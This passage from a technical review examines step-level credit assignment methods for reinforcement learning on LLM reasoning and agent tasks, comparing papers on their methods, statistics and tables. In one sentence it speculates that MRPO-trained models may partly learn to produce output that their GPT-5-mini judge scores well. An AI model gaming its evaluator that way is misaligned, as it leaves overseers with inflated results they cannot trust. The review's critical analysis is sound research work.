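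VPPO's lead over GRPO is larger with repeated attempts. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, VPPO solved 53.4%, 59.9% and 70.6% of the questions within 128 attempts, compared with 49.9%, 53.3% and 68.1% for GRPO. This fits the idea that rewarding good prefixes preserves alternative approaches. VPPO was not sensitive to α between 0.3 and 0.7, but at 0.9 its score fell to 33.0%, below GRPO, because a sound start that ends in a wrong answer then earns almost as much as a solution. Using the PRM makes each update take about 1.1 times as long, which adds far less time than rollouts would.

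If the settings are reported correctly, RTS is in effect GRPO plus a ranking of the wrong traces in all-fail groups. A wrong trace with a share $\rho$ of sound steps gets a reward of $1/(1+e^{20-10\rho})$, which stays below 0.0001 even when nearly every step is sound. Such small rewards make almost no difference in a group with a correct trace, but in an all-fail group, dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns them into advantages of normal size. RTS did worse than GRPO on both base models, so getting some signal from all-fail groups was not enough to improve on GRPO. It probably matters that RTS rewards the best wrong trace as a whole, including its errors, whereas VPPO rewards only the sound part of a wrong trace.

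### A theorem about hard problems

Liu and colleagues also prove that rewarding good prefixes can save an exponential number of samples. In their model, a solution consists of $H$ steps with two options each, and only one of the $2^H$ possible paths is correct. The model starts by choosing at random. With a reward only for the right answer, it needs at least on the order of $2^H/(\eta H)$ samples to become reliable, where η is the learning rate. With the prefix reward, it needs at most on the order of

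$$\frac{H}{\eta\alpha}\log\frac{H}{\varepsilon}$$

samples, where ε is the failure rate it is allowed to keep. Leaving out the learning rate and the other factors, 20 steps give about 52,000 against 20.

With an outcome reward, the model learns nothing until it chooses correctly 20 times in a row, which takes about a million attempts on average. With the prefix reward, half of the first attempts get the first step right, and the reward reinforces that step. The model soon gets it right almost every time, then learns each later step in the same way.

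The proof's assumptions are far from a typical training run. A language model doesn't start out guessing. If it chooses the right option 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, it solves the problem in about 36% of attempts, and at 80% it still succeeds about once in 87 attempts. The proof also treats every wrong step as final, whereas real problems have more than one correct path and a model can recover from some errors. Finally, the proof assumes that the first-error detector is never wrong.

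That detector also supplies information the outcome reward doesn't contain, because it has access to the correct path and reveals a little of it with each sample. Rollouts from the model itself would reveal nothing, since almost all of them would fail from any early prefix. The theorem therefore describes how much outside knowledge helps on nearly impossible problems. It also has little bearing on penalties, because the update in the proof subtracts no group mean, and the wrong part of a trace gets no reward rather than a negative one.

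### The harm done by penalising sound tokens

The VPPO experiments don't separate the effect of rewarding good prefixes from the effect of no longer penalizing them. In 2025, Deng, Ren and colleagues studied that penalty in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. They found that during GRPO training the probability of correct traces sometimes barely rises or even falls, although GRPO rewards these traces directly. They call this *lazy likelihood displacement* and attribute it to penalizing every token in a wrong trace equally. A wrong trace often shares much of its text with a correct one, so lowering the probability of its sound tokens also makes the correct trace less likely.

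Their remedy, NTHR, uses the correct traces in a group to identify which tokens in the wrong traces most harm the correct ones when penalised, and reduces the penalty on those tokens. This improved mathematics results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. NTHR needs no judge, PRM or extra rollouts, but it can't help in an all-fail group, which has no correct trace to protect.

A uniform penalty falls most heavily on the sound tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. A model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. When training penalises a token that had probability $\pi$, it lowers that token's score in proportion to $1-\pi$, and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability. If the model gives "96" a probability of 99% after "12 trays of 8 rolls make", $1-\pi$ is only 0.01. If it chooses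 a good but unusual approach that had a probability of 30%, $1-\pi$ is 0.7. The penalty therefore has little effect on routine text and falls mainly on the points where the model had a real choice, including both choices that caused the failure and good ideas that a later mistake spoiled.

This may also explain why the never-negative rule helped only the instruction-tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model's prefixes are of higher quality and should be protected more. A weaker model's error-free prefixes may still reflect poor choices, in which case a mild penalty does no harm.

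### Two other ways to divide the penalty

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) penalises early errors more than late ones. The models answer questions about medical images, and GPT-5-mini judges each sentence of their reasoning against a reference explanation. Traces with an early first error ended in a wrong answer more often, and more of their later steps were wrong. Jung and colleagues conclude that early errors cause the later ones, but hard images could produce a similar pattern by causing errors throughout a trace, including at the start.

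Their method, MRPO, changes the advantages only when the final answer is wrong. For a trace of $K$ steps with GRPO advantage $A$, an invalid step $k$ gets

$$-\exp\left(1-\frac{k-1}{K-1}\right)|A|$$

and a valid step gets $+|A|$. In a trace of five steps, an invalid first step gets 2.7 times the penalty of an invalid last step. The formula has an odd side effect. The further a wrong trace falls below its group's average, the larger $|A|$ becomes and the more MRPO rewards the trace's valid steps.

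MRPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO on all four models tested. The share of early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, but the training reward and this measurement both used GPT-5-mini as the judge, with the same criteria. Some of the drop may therefore come from the models learning to produce output that GPT-5-mini scores well.

*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to steps that later steps depend on. Its method, RECAP, uses a language model to label whether each step supports a later one, gives it useful context or is only repeated by it. RECAP then assigns the final answer a responsibility of 1 and distributes it back through the steps the answer relies on, with the most weight on support and none on repetition. A second score measures how much a step raises the model's probability of writing the correct answer if it had to answer immediately.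 The product of this score and the step's responsibility determines how much of the trace's GRPO advantage the step gets.

In the baker trace, each step depends on the one before, so all five have the same responsibility and differ only in the second score. With made-up log-probability changes of +0.2, +0.3, −0.8, −0.1 and −0.1, and the method's weights at full strength, a uniform penalty of −0.25 becomes −0.17, −0.15, −0.46, −0.23 and −0.23. The faulty division gets the largest share, but the sound steps are still penalized. When every trace in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is 0, so each step's share is also 0.

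RECAP is mainly meant to shorten reasoning. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it used 8% to 31% fewer tokens than GRPO on four benchmarks, with accuracy 2.0 to 3.7 points higher. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reduction in tokens mostly to less dead-end reasoning. This reduction must come largely from correct traces, where unused steps aren't rewarded. In a wrong trace, a long detour that doesn't feed into the final answer has little responsibility for it and so avoids most of the penalty, even if the detour used up the space the model needed for a better attempt.

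### When penalising whole traces is enough

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that step-level credit may be unnecessary. The experiments separated the two halves of the outcome reward. Some runs trained only on correct traces, and others only penalised wrong traces, each as a whole. Penalties alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B at every number of attempts tested, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Training only on correct traces raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered it with many, because the model's solutions became less varied.

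The calculation above helps explain how a model can learn from penalties alone. Suppose that after "90 rolls in bags of 5 make" it writes "16" with a probability of 50%, "18" with 40% and "20" with 10%. One penalty on "16", with a step size of 1, changes these to about 30%, 59% and 11%. Most of the lost probability goes to "18" because it was already the most likely alternative. The probabilities of routine tokens in the same trace hardly change. If "18" had started at 1% and "20" at 49%, the same penalty would mostly have raised the probability of "20", which is also wrong. Negative reinforcement works well when the right continuation is already the most likely alternative, which is plausible for Qwen models on standard mathematics problems.

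Zhu and colleagues' results are compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that DPO with whole wrong traces did not beat supervised fine-tuning, because the two studies concern different training regimes. Setlur and colleagues took their wrong traces from a fixed dataset, so training kept lowering the probability of text that the model had already stopped writing. Online training stops penalizing a mistake once it disappears from the samples. Zhu and colleagues compared penalties with rewards, so their results don't show whether penalizing single steps works better than penalizing whole traces. Liu and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' study but don't use its method, negative reinforcement, as a baseline for VPPO, although both teams trained Qwen3-4B. It would be a more demanding baseline than GRPO because it applies a fixed penalty instead of comparing traces within a group, and so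 also gets a signal from groups in which every trace fails.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie make a theoretical case for outcome rewards in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, also from 2025. They prove that learning from outcome rewards needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, provided the states and actions a good policy would visit appear often enough in the data. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from missing information in the outcomes. VinePPO is consistent with this, since it gets better results than PPO from the same outcome reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also show that when rollouts are available, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward.

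The exponential gap in VPPO's theorem is consistent with this because the theorem's setting fails the coverage condition. A model that guesses between two options at each of 20 steps completes the correct path about once in a million attempts, whereas a good policy always completes it. The guarantee weakens as the ratio between these success rates grows, and here the ratio is $2^{20}$. For a model that chooses correctly 95% of the time at each step, the ratio is only 2.8, and the model succeeds often enough to learn from outcome rewards.

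## Locating the failing step without rollouts at every step

Rollouts from every step take too much compute on long traces, so several teams locate the failing step by other means. A PRM or a language model can judge the text, a small network can read the activations of the model that wrote it, or the model can diagnose its own failure. These methods all use much less compute, but it is less clear how often they find the right step, partly because they don't all look for the same one.

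### First-error detectors

The usual test is ProcessBench, the first-error benchmark from the earlier comparison of PRMs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues published it in 2024, with labels from human annotators. If $a_f$ is a detector's accuracy on flawed solutions and $a_s$ its accuracy on sound ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. The PRM mentioned earlier accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found only 4% of the errors, so its F1 is about 8, although its two accuracies average almost 50%. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* that trained PRMs did worse than prompted language models on ProcessBench problems outside the PRMs' training distribution.

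F1 is only partly relevant to credit assignment. Once the answer check has rejected a trace, the detector only has to locate the error, so accuracy on flawed solutions matters most. The rule for turning scores into a location also matters. Suppose a PRM gives four steps the scores 0.9, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.2. The first step below VPPO's threshold of 0.8 is step 2, but the largest drop is at step 4.

Thresholds are risky on long traces because false alarms accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, it flags a sound step before the first error in 10% of traces whose first error is at step 6 and in 63% of those whose first error is at step 50. A detector that locates errors accurately in short traces may therefore not do so in long ones.

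The first error is also a less natural target in long traces, since a model may correct it and make others. A 2025 benchmark by He, Li and colleagues therefore labels every erroneous section of a long trace. Subhnil and colleagues add that annotators can disagree about which step is wrong.

### SAPO: a proposal and two checks

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, combine a verifier with a few rollouts. The verifier scores every step of a trace from 0 to 1 and proposes the step with the largest drop in score from the previous step as the first error. The model then samples rollouts from only two prefixes, one ending just before the proposed step and one ending with it. A prefix counts as good if at least one of its rollouts succeeds.

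- If only the earlier prefix is good, the check confirms the proposal.
- If both are good, the proposal came too early, and SAPO relabels the proposed step as correct.
- If neither is good, the proposal came too late, and SAPO relabels the step before it as wrong.

The corrected labels then train the verifier for the next round. In the baker trace, the verifier might score the five steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. The largest drop is at step 3, and the rollouts from the earlier example (4 of 8 correct after step 2, none after step 3) would confirm that location. This check takes 16 rollouts, compared with 40 for a full scan. But when a proposal fails the check, SAPO moves the proposed location by only one step and doesn't check the new one. If the verifier proposes step 12 and the error is at step 4, the corrected label is still seven steps off.

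SAPO's labelling took a third to a half as much computation as rollouts from every step, and about the same as OmegaPRM's binary search or slightly less. The reduction is modest because GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps, so SAPO samples from two prefixes instead of a handful. On a trace of 100 steps, SAPO would still sample from two prefixes, while binary search would need about seven, but the step SAPO identified would depend almost entirely on the verifier's initial prediction.

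That guess was often wrong. On GSM8K, the rollouts contradicted 51% to 61% of the verifier's labels, depending on the model and training round. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, they contradicted 63% to 78%. The rates fell a little when both verifier and model had been through three rounds of training. These figures include correct traces, so they don't measure how often the verifier mislocates a failing step. The models had only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, and small models often fail to reach the right answer even from a sound prefix, so some of the contradicted labels were probably right. Still, a verifier this unreliable shouldn't be used to choose which steps to penalise unless its labels are checked.

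After three rounds, SAPO beat GRPO on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B (34.2% against 26.5%) and Gemma-2-2B (49.7% against 44.7%), but not with Qwen2.5-0.5B (41.6% against 46.2%). These results are little evidence about the effect of penalising single steps, because SAPO averages the step scores over each trace and trains on preferences between whole traces.

The DPO studies lack a random-step control, but an ablation by Chen and colleagues comes close to one. They checked and corrected a random step instead of the one the verifier proposed, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.8 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of such a difference is nearly two points, so the verifier's choice of step may not have affected the final model.

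### Reading the model's hidden states

While a model writes, it computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. A *probe* is a small network trained to predict something from these hidden states. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Subhnil and colleagues tested several probes on the traces they had sorted into capability gaps, single-step failures and near misses.

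The *confidence probe* learns from final answers to predict whether a trace will end correctly. Given one correct and one wrong trace, it scores the correct one higher 81% of the time, compared with 77% to 78% for a classifier using eleven simple features of the text. But the 8B probe missed many wrong traces, giving at least a 50% chance of being correct to 81% of single-step failures, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses.

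The high miss rates are partly due to the 0.5 cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces are correct, so a well-calibrated probe with little evidence either way predicts about 0.83, and only strong evidence lowers that below 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms.

The order of the three types also depends on which probe reads the hidden states. At 8B, the confidence probe scored a single-step failure above a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained on rollout success rates for wrong traces, did so only 40% of the time on the same hidden states. The two probes differed in other ways too, so the training labels may not be the only cause.

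Finding the failing step is a separate task, and Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a very simple baseline. Failing steps under the no-recovery rule tend to come late, so the *length rule* always guesses the same relative position. For a trace of $L$ steps it predicts step

$$t = \operatorname{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

with $f$ fitted on other problems. If $f$ is 0.75, the guess for a 21-step trace is step 15, whatever the trace contains. A guess counts as a hit if it lies within two steps of the labelled one.

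The main competing method was the *pointer probe*, which reads a finished trace and learns directly from labelled failing steps. The team also tried a *value probe*, which predicts the success rate after each step and uses those predictions to locate the failing step.

| Probe | Test traces | Hits, probe | Hits, length rule | Runs won by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% and 45.2% in two training settings | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
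| Pointer probe, 4B, second set of rollouts | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| Value probe, 8B | 2,805 to 2,918 per run | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The pointer probe lost all ten runs, but in the better setting it trailed by only 0.6 points on average (95% interval for the difference: −2.6 to +1.4). The runs also shared training and test problems, so they aren't ten independent results. At 4B, the probe did about as well as a rule that ignores the content of the trace, which is still poor for a network that takes the whole trace as input.

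The probe had probably learned something beyond length, though. On about a third of the traces in each run, one method scored a hit and the other missed, and each method accounted for roughly half of those hits. Averaging the pointer probes from five runs beat the length rule by 2.6 points in one training setting, with the interval just above zero, and by an inconclusive 1.7 points in the other.

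The value probe did worse, and its predicted success rates were further from the measured ones than if it had predicted zero everywhere. The length rule is a fairer baseline than predicting zero, because most of the measured rates are low, which favors predicting zero. For example, if three quarters of the rates are 0 and the rest are 0.4, predicting zero gives an average error of 0.10, while always predicting the true mean of 0.1 gives 0.15.

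The study's labels come from 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step, so nobody knows what score a perfect probe would get. In one check, the estimates agreed with a more thorough reference about 75% of the time with 16 rollouts and 64% with 8. Subhnil and colleagues think label noise is the main obstacle.

The team also found an error in the stored data. The probes should have read the hidden states at the end of each step, but padding shifted the positions by up to 512 tokens. For about half of the traces, the vector meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The team didn't repeat the experiments with corrected positions. Finally, every trace comes from Qwen3 on hard mathematics, and most of the probes read only layers 23 and 24. The result rules out these probes as a replacement for rollouts, but a better probe may exist.

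### What a prefix cannot reveal

A probe that reads only the text so far also can't recover the highest remaining value exactly if that value depends on how the trace continues, as Subhnil and colleagues proved. Suppose a prefix has a continuation value of 0.2. In half of the failed traces that begin this way, the value rises to 0.6 before the model goes wrong. In the other half, it only falls. The highest remaining value $V_t^*$ is 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, but the probe gets the same input for both, so it must give the same output. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 in both groups.

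More data or better labels can't fix this. A probe could still learn the average of $V_t^*$, or the ordinary continuation value, which depends only on the prefix.

This limit doesn't explain the results in the table, because the pointer probe reads the whole trace. Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how much the highest remaining value varies between continuations. The limit hardly matters for training, because training can happen after the trace is finished, but it matters more for a monitor that tries to stop a model as soon as it goes wrong.

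### FAULT: the model diagnoses its own failures

Two recent methods measure credit inside failed attempts, but on agent tasks. In ALFWorld, for example, a model does household chores in a text-based world, and each step consists of one action and the environment's response. Failures are easier to interpret there than in mathematics because the response shows what each action did.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to diagnose its own finished attempts. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, first writes example diagnoses, each with an error type, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program checks that the quotation appears in that step. It rejected under 5% of the stronger model's claims, but it doesn't check whether the action was a mistake. The model in training learns to write diagnoses in the same format.

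FAULT estimates a weight for each type of error by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task and measuring how strongly that type is associated with failure. The type most strongly associated with failure gets a weight of 1. An attempt's total penalty depends on its error rates and these weights. FAULT divides the penalty only among steps with a diagnosed error, in proportion to the weights of their errors. If an attempt has three needless returns to a place already searched, weighted 0.5 each, and one wrong-object error, weighted 1, the wrong-object error takes 40% of the penalty and each return takes 20%.

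To check whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, review 300 failed attempts without access to the penalties. In each attempt, it marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have made the attempt succeed. They compared FAULT with GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts.

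| | FAULT | GiGPO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty exactly on the judge's step | 27% | 7% | 3% |
| Largest penalty within one step of it | 34% | 12% | 10% |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.494 | 0.303 | 0.266 |

The random figure is exact because every failed attempt has 30 steps. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the judge's step when a method orders the steps by penalty, again allowing an error of one step. FAULT is clearly better than chance, but two times out of three its largest penalty is more than one step away from the judge's choice. GiGPO's figures come from 300 of its own failures, so the two methods weren't scored on the same attempts.

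A mechanical test that doesn't rely on a judge also supports the result. A step is wasted when its action is valid but the environment returns "Nothing happens". FAULT gave such steps 3.7 times the penalty they would get under an even split, while GRPO and GiGPO gave them about half the even-split penalty. However, a wasted step didn't necessarily cause the failure.

At the start of reinforcement learning, the diagnoser placed the main error within two steps of the stronger model's location on 48% of held-out attempts, below its designers' target of 60%. Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT completed 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting checkpoint. On question answering with at most four steps, FAULT did 2.7 points worse than GiGPO. These results suggest that locating errors may matter more in long attempts, but each comes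 from a single training run, and no ablation isolates the effect of the penalty's location.

### Asking whether each step made progress

Fan and colleagues use an outside model with no task-specific training. Their *decision model*, a closed commercial model called Jev 1.13, answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It reads the log of an attempt, including whether the attempt succeeded, and answers one question per step: did this step make progress towards completing the task? The resulting credit is

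$$c = \frac{p-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}$$

where $p$ is the probability for that step, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the group's eight attempts. Training adds a multiple of $c$ to the usual advantage. For example, if the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a step with a probability of 0.45 gets +1.5 and one with 0.05 gets −0.5.

Steps can receive credit even when no attempt succeeds. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and in 14 of 16 groups in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one of the failed ALFWorld groups, opening the fridge and taking the potato scored high, while actions that had no effect scored near zero. Across the failed groups, steps that reached a new place, opened something or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the tenth with the most credit.

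This separates useful steps from useless ones but doesn't identify a failing step. An attempt can have thirty low-scoring steps, and the one that ruined it may not have the lowest score. The credit is closer to VPPO's reward for good prefixes than to a penalty for one decisive error.

Such scores can mislead, as they did in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching scored 0.46. Training on these differences taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although it can succeed only by buying something. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with purchases. Any method that penalises decisive steps could have the same problem, because the decisive step is often an action the model needs to learn to do well, and a penalty may teach it to avoid that action.

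With these settings, the credit raised GRPO's success rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Scoring took under 2% of the training time on ALFWorld. The quality of the scores mattered. When a simple rule credited every action that had some new effect, the agent learned to look around without getting anything done and did worse than plain GRPO.

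### How far to trust a judge

The figures for FAULT treat Qwen3.8-Max's choice of step as correct. A second blind labelling of 48 attempts agreed with the first to within one step in 75% of cases, with a margin of error of about 12 points. An independent repeat of the judging wouldn't do much better than that, so about 75% is a better benchmark for FAULT's 34% than 100%.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. The judge had to pick the step whose correction would most likely have led to success, but nobody corrected that step and reran the attempt to check. The judge is also a language model, and FAULT's diagnoser learned from one, so the two may agree because both pick the most conspicuous mistake. That would favor FAULT over GiGPO, which derives its penalties from outcomes.

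Chen and colleagues built SAPO's first-error benchmarks by having GPT-4o mark the first wrong step. They then removed unreliable cases by hand, dropping wrong solutions in which no wrong step could be identified and correct solutions that contained wrong steps. By their description of the sampling, this removed about 4% of the mathematics solutions and half of the programming solutions. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the benchmarks can't test how a method handles spurious steps or failures that no single step explains.

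A judge's verdict is therefore good enough to show that one method places its penalties much better than another, especially when both are judged on the same traces. It is weak evidence that a particular step caused a particular failure, since the earlier comparison by Zhang and colleagues showed that rollouts often identify a different step.

SAPO's two-prefix check would test a judge with relatively few rollouts. For 300 traces with 16 rollouts from each prefix, it takes 9,600, whereas a full scan of 30 steps per trace takes 144,000. If the success rate doesn't fall at the step the judge picked, that step probably didn't cause the failure. The check works only on problems the model sometimes solves. On the rest, the label's accuracy depends entirely on how well the judge understands the problem.

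## Replacing the failing step with a correction

Penalising a wrong step lowers its probability but doesn't ensure that the correct step replaces it. In the earlier baker example where the correct "18" started at 1%, penalising "16" mostly raised the probability of "20", which is also wrong, and lowered that of "18" to about 0.9%. Training directly on "18" with the same step size raised its probability to 4.3% and made both wrong numbers less likely.

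Self-Explore's pairs do include a preferred text, but it comes from the model's own successful rollouts, and on the hardest problems there aren't any.

### Intervention Training

Yang and colleagues instead get the correction from a reference solution, which many mathematics datasets include. They rely on the idea that a model can compare its trace with a worked solution even when it couldn't have found that solution itself. Their method, Intervention Training (InT), works as follows:

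1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model then reads the reference solution and its own trace, checks the trace step by step, names the first critical error and writes one replacement step, called an intervention.
3. The model samples 32 rollouts from the good prefix plus the intervention. The intervention goes into the training set if at least one rollout succeeds.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the good prefix and the intervention, but not on what follows.
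5. The fine-tuned model goes through ordinary GRPO with outcome rewards.

A critical error is a false statement or a fallacy that the model never corrects in the trace. Unlike the first-invalid-step rule, this definition excludes mistakes that the model later corrected. Interventions usually have fewer than 200 tokens, while a full trace averages nearly 7,000. The fine-tuning in step 4 doesn't penalize the wrong step, which becomes less likely only because the intervention becomes more likely.

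### The test on unsolved problems

Before training, the team tested the interventions on the 334 Omni-MATH problems mentioned earlier, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

| Rollouts start from | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| the problem | 40 | 0.098% |
| the good prefix | 31 | 0.073% |
| the good prefix and the original wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| the good prefix and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
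| the good prefix and a correction written with it | 80 | 1.56% |
| the same, with the correction written by a 30-billion-parameter model | 101 | 2.87% |

Replacing the wrong step raised the success rate 22-fold, although more than 98% of the rollouts still failed and 254 problems remained unsolved.

The paper gives 32 rollouts per problem, but this can't be right for the first rows. Solving 40 of 334 problems with 32 rollouts each would mean a success rate of at least 0.37%. The reported rates fit 128 rollouts per problem, which would give about 42, 31 and 30 successes in the first three rows, or roughly one per solved problem. The differences between these rows could therefore be due to chance, but the jump to 80 problems is too large for that.

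Only deleting the wrong step didn't help, since the model solved 31 problems from the good prefix and 40 from scratch. This seems to conflict with the AIME pilot by Liu and colleagues, where good prefixes led to some correct answers, and it differs from an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues. In the forerunner of InT, *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, a separate oracle, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the corrections. The team tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 235 problems it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The model solved 98 of them from scratch, 120 from the good prefix and 145 with Gemini's correction. The success rate rose from 0.97% to 2.37% and then to 3.72%, so about half of the improvement came from removing the error.

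One possible reason is that the smaller model's problems were easier for it. It solved them from scratch ten times as often as Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the 334, so it could more often finish from a good start. Gemini may also have located the errors more accurately. If a weaker judge marks an error too late, the supposedly good prefix still contains it. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they don't show which matters more.

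### Which part to train on

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of fine-tuning on the interventions, again on 235 problems. These results are from before reinforcement learning.

| Text the model learns to write | Only corrections that led to a success | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| good prefix and correction | yes | 202 | 7.71% |
| good prefix and correction | no | 196 | 5.06% |
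| correction only, with the prefix as input | yes | 162 | 2.87% |
| good prefix, correction and a successful continuation | yes | 111 | 2.31% |

They argue that the model needs to learn the prefix because otherwise it might start the solution differently and make a different error, which the correction doesn't address. Self-Explore, by contrast, only protects the good prefix from the penalty.

Adding the successful continuation did the most harm, although in Self-Explore, pairs had worked better when the chosen text was a complete continuation rather than a single good step. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a whole continuation narrows the range of solutions the model explores. Length may also play a part, because Self-Explore used short solutions, whereas here a continuation of thousands of tokens could outweigh a correction of under 200.

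The filter improved the results but shrank the set of problems. Of 4,048 hard problems, only 1,076 had a correction that led to at least one success. InT used about 130,000 rollouts to check the corrections, but only from one point in each trace.

### Results after reinforcement learning

The final comparison uses Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 400 steps of GRPO for every method. The four test sets contain competition problems, mostly at olympiad level. On AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist, a problem counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

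| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.68 | 41.61 | 26.24 | 20.79 | 5.53 | 21.17 |
| GRPO alone | 23.46 | 46.46 | 35.21 | 22.72 | 13.47 | 28.26 |
| GRPO with hints | 16.89 | 47.27 | 33.34 | 22.23 | 23.06 | 28.56 |
| reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.56 | 27.45 | 25.19 | 20.51 | 19.07 | 20.76 |
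| rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.53 | 38.65 | 36.72 | 23.93 | 23.19 | 27.60 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.62 | 49.77 | 36.16 | 28.22 | 28.83 | 33.72 |

The reported average includes the reward on the training problems, where InT has its largest lead. On the four test sets alone, InT averages 34.9 and GRPO 32.0, so the lead shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.0.

The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model on IMO-AnswerBench, but GRPO alone achieves almost 12 of them. The remaining 2.16 points amount to less than one problem on the 40-problem test set. Most of the other IMO-AnswerBench problems were candidates for the training set, so the test also isn't fully independent of the training data. InT's 5.5-point lead over GRPO on Apex Shortlist is stronger evidence for the method, as is its lead on all four test sets.

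The comparison has no PRM baseline. Yang and colleagues say that good PRMs weren't available for Qwen3 models and that training one takes a lot of computation, citing a series of PRMs that needed about three million rollouts. But Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with a PRM in the same month, so some PRM baseline would have been possible. It would help show whether corrections work better than step-level rewards on the same problems.

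The earlier experiments with Gemini also suggest that training on corrections can reduce the number of problems needed for GRPO. A model fine-tuned on Gemini's corrections and then trained with GRPO on 64 problems averaged nearly two points higher on seven benchmarks than a model trained with GRPO on 1,216 problems without corrections. However, more than half of this lead came from one competition, and the baseline's additional problems were easier and came from another dataset. The corrections also gave the smaller model information it didn't have, since they came from a much stronger model.

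### Is it the location or the information?

InT's gain could come from finding the failing step or from what the reference solution reveals about the problem. Removing the reference solution lowered the success rate from 1.56% to 0.171%, which suggests that the information in it matters a great deal. However, a model without the reference solution may also misplace the error, so removing it can change both the location and the correction.

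In the good-prefix run, which changes less, the model had used the reference solution to locate the error but got no correction, and it did no better than when it started from scratch. On these problems, knowing where to restart helped little without a correction.

The prompt also requires the correction to include every key insight needed to solve the problem, though it forbids stating the final answer. In one example, the question is how few distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms an integer sequence can contain if it never becomes periodic. The model had wrongly concluded that there must be infinitely many. Its correction describes a suitable sequence of 0s and 1s and includes the fact that this sequence has exactly $k+1$ distinct blocks of length $k$. Setting $k$ to 2,025 gives 2,026, yet the model concluded in its self-check that the correction didn't reveal the answer.

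Information alone doesn't fully explain the final results, though. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions provides at least as much information, yet after GRPO that model scored slightly lower on average than the untrained model. Self-reflection, where the model rewrites its whole solution using the reference solution, also did worse than InT on average. Yang and colleagues attribute this to style. The base model gives InT's training texts a higher probability than either alternative, since most of each text is its own writing. Fine-tuning on less familiar text made the model's predictions more random, which they consider a poor starting point for reinforcement learning.

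Another test compared corrections with hints taken from the first third of the reference solution. On 176 problems that the model hadn't solved in 16 attempts with a hint, it solved 11 from a hint plus the good prefix, 18 from the correction and 25 from both combined. Choosing problems that the model had failed to solve with hints puts hints at a disadvantage. Still, combining the two seems to have helped, which suggests that a single correction doesn't contain everything useful in the solution.

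Two further runs would more cleanly separate the effect of where the correction is placed from the effect of the information it contains. One would use the reference solution to find the error, then have the model write the correction without seeing that solution. The other would insert a correction based on the reference solution at a random step.

*TISD* (2026) comes closer to such a test, on programming problems. The teacher is the student model given extra information, such as a successful solution or an error message. The experiment finds the position in a failed attempt where the teacher's and student's predictions differ most, forces one token there and lets the student write the rest. With Qwen3-8B, 9.9% of failed attempts then succeeded when the forced token was the teacher's choice, compared with 1.7% when it was the original token. The choice of token made the difference, since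 the position was the same in both cases. However, the percentages imply only about 18 successes against 3, and there was almost no effect with the 4B model and none with the 1.7B model. The chosen position was also often in comments or other text outside the code, so it wasn't necessarily an error.

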